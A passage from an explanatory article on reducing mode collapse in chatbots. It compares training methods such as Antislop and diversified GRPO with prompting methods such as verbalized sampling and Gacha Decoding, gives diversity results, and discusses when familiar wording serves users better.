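Albalak and colleagues tested these methods as rivals to their own, using an AI judge to score quality. Darling improved quality but added little variety. Diversified GRPO doubled the variety and slightly lowered quality, but quality fell much more with the extra reward. When the researchers then raised its group size from 8 to 64, the answers moved further from the original model's, but the number of different answers fell to 24.5, which suggests that a chatbot can replace its old habits with new ones.

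None of this specifically targets familiar phrasing. Six jokes with different puns count as different even if all six begin "Why did the coffee". *Antislop*, whose lists of overused phrases appeared earlier, targets the phrases themselves. One of its tools checks the chatbot's output for listed phrases, and when it finds one, it returns to where the phrase began and makes the chatbot continue differently. Another retrains the model at exactly the points where these phrases begin, and cut overused phrases by about 90% while maintaining performance on mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. Using DPO against the same phrases removed fewer of them and made the writing worse.

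A list of phrases can only deal with habits that someone has already noticed. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned common character names, other names took their place. Similarly, Ferrara and colleagues found that the older length penalty, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but made Markdown more common than DPO had.

For stories, changing the SFT examples could help more than any of these methods, because Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can raise or lower diversity depending on the model and the data, so the loss isn't inevitable. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) adds tags that mark where a creative passage starts and ends. In most of the model families tested, models trained this way wrote more varied stories, generally without a loss of quality.

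### Asking for several answers at once

People who can't retrain a chatbot can still change what they ask for. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The user or a program can then pick one at random.

Zhang and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a chatbot that has collapsed completely and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. It tells the same joke whenever it is asked for one. If it is asked for a list of jokes instead, the list is always the same, but a random pick from it varies. If the list also gives each joke's probability, picking in proportion to those probabilities could reproduce the base model's original range of jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove only that a list with the right probabilities is possible, not that a chatbot would write it.

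Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that chatbots can come close to the base model's probabilities. Asked for US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, roughly matched how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. The match may not hold for jokes. In the illustration that supplied the two coffee jokes, the five probabilities add up to only 0.47, and the list doesn't include the police-report joke, although the ordinary prompt produced it all five times. If the probabilities matched the base model's, that joke should be near the top, according to Zhang and colleagues' theory.

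Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on several chatbots. They calculated a diversity score from embeddings, where 0 means all the outputs have the same meaning and higher numbers mean more variety. They also had 30 people per task rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
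| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieves 89% of verbalized sampling's gain in the diversity score and 93% of its gain in human ratings, so also asking for probabilities adds little. For poems, a plain list achieves 66% of the gain in the diversity score but only 35% of the gain in human ratings. For stories, human raters saw almost no benefit from a plain list but did see one from verbalized sampling.

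Given the opening "Without a goodbye", one chatbot wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanished and a man named Liam looked for her. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song.

The human raters judged only how different the outputs were, not which ones they would rather read. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered an AI judge's quality scores by 4.3 points for smaller chatbots and 2.7 for larger ones. A version that had the chatbot reason first largely avoided the drop. Generating five answers also takes longer and costs more than generating one. The chatbot has to be capable enough to follow the request, and Zephyr's 7B model mostly wasn't when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked it for improbable stories.

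### Tests on newer models

Later tests have found less benefit from asking the model for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt covered 92.8% of the possible answers and a verbalized version of it covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the verbalized version covered slightly more, 93.8% against 92.4%.

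*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and found that asking for a plain list of answers often beat verbalized sampling. The paper suggests that lists did better than in earlier work partly because the researchers tuned the number of answers per list and generated many more answers in total.

Their own method goes beyond a list of answers by randomizing each decision behind an answer. For a coffee joke, the chatbot would first name the decisions that shape a joke, such as its form and subject. It would then list options for the first decision, and a random number generator would choose one. The chatbot would list options for the next decision with that choice in mind, and so on until it could write the joke. On everyday open-ended requests to Opus 4.8, about 55 answers produced this way were as varied as 256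 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. The comparison counted only answers close to or above the model's usual quality.

When Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists of options instead of leaving the choice to a random number generator, the diversity score fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because the model kept choosing options near the middle.

Albalak and colleagues instead trained a small model to write a hint for each request. For a request to describe a time traveller's first impression, one hint was to focus on an object that shouldn't exist in that era. With no further training, four commercial models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many different answers when they received the hints, and an AI judge rated these answers slightly better than those given without hints.

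### Why a working prompt doesn't identify the cause

Zhang and colleagues present verbalized sampling as a remedy that follows from typicality bias, but it could work just as well if the bias didn't exist. When a chatbot writes a list of jokes, the earlier ones are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. This helps whether it learned its usual joke from annotators' choices, SFT examples or another chatbot. Geng and colleagues' method worked even on models set to choose the most probable token every time. A chatbot can therefore produce varied answers without drawing at random from its own probabilities or recovering the base model's.

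In Zhang and colleagues' own test, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 wrote poems. With an ordinary prompt, the diversity score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, so SFT accounted for 71% of the loss up to that point. Verbalized sampling kept the score at about 30 throughout, including after SFT, when the model hadn't yet trained on any preference pairs. It therefore recovers variety that annotators' comparisons can't have removed directly.

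### When familiar wording is better

Many users are better off with familiar wording. Someone who asks how to take a medicine wants to read "take two tablets with food", and a less familiar phrase would only slow them down. Arnon and Snider's experiment suggests that readers process common phrases faster. A chatbot that learned to avoid typical wording might also use more jargon, and people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually rejected answers with added jargon.

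Repetition also matters less in such cases. Someone who asks once about a medicine loses nothing if a million others receive the same sentence, and pharmacists may prefer the wording to be consistent. Repetition is a problem when a user asks for five jokes and gets the same one five times, or when a magazine editor finds a character named Elara in every submission.

This defence is limited because wording typical of a model may be unfamiliar to the person asking, and familiar phrasing might make a wrong medical answer harder to notice.

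Developers can train for variety only on requests that call for it. Albalak and colleagues had an AI judge score prompts for how open-ended, complex and creative they were, and trained only on the 21,075 that scored highly. Prompting for variety is even easier to limit, because a user can ask the same chatbot for five different jokes and then for a single plain instruction about tablets.
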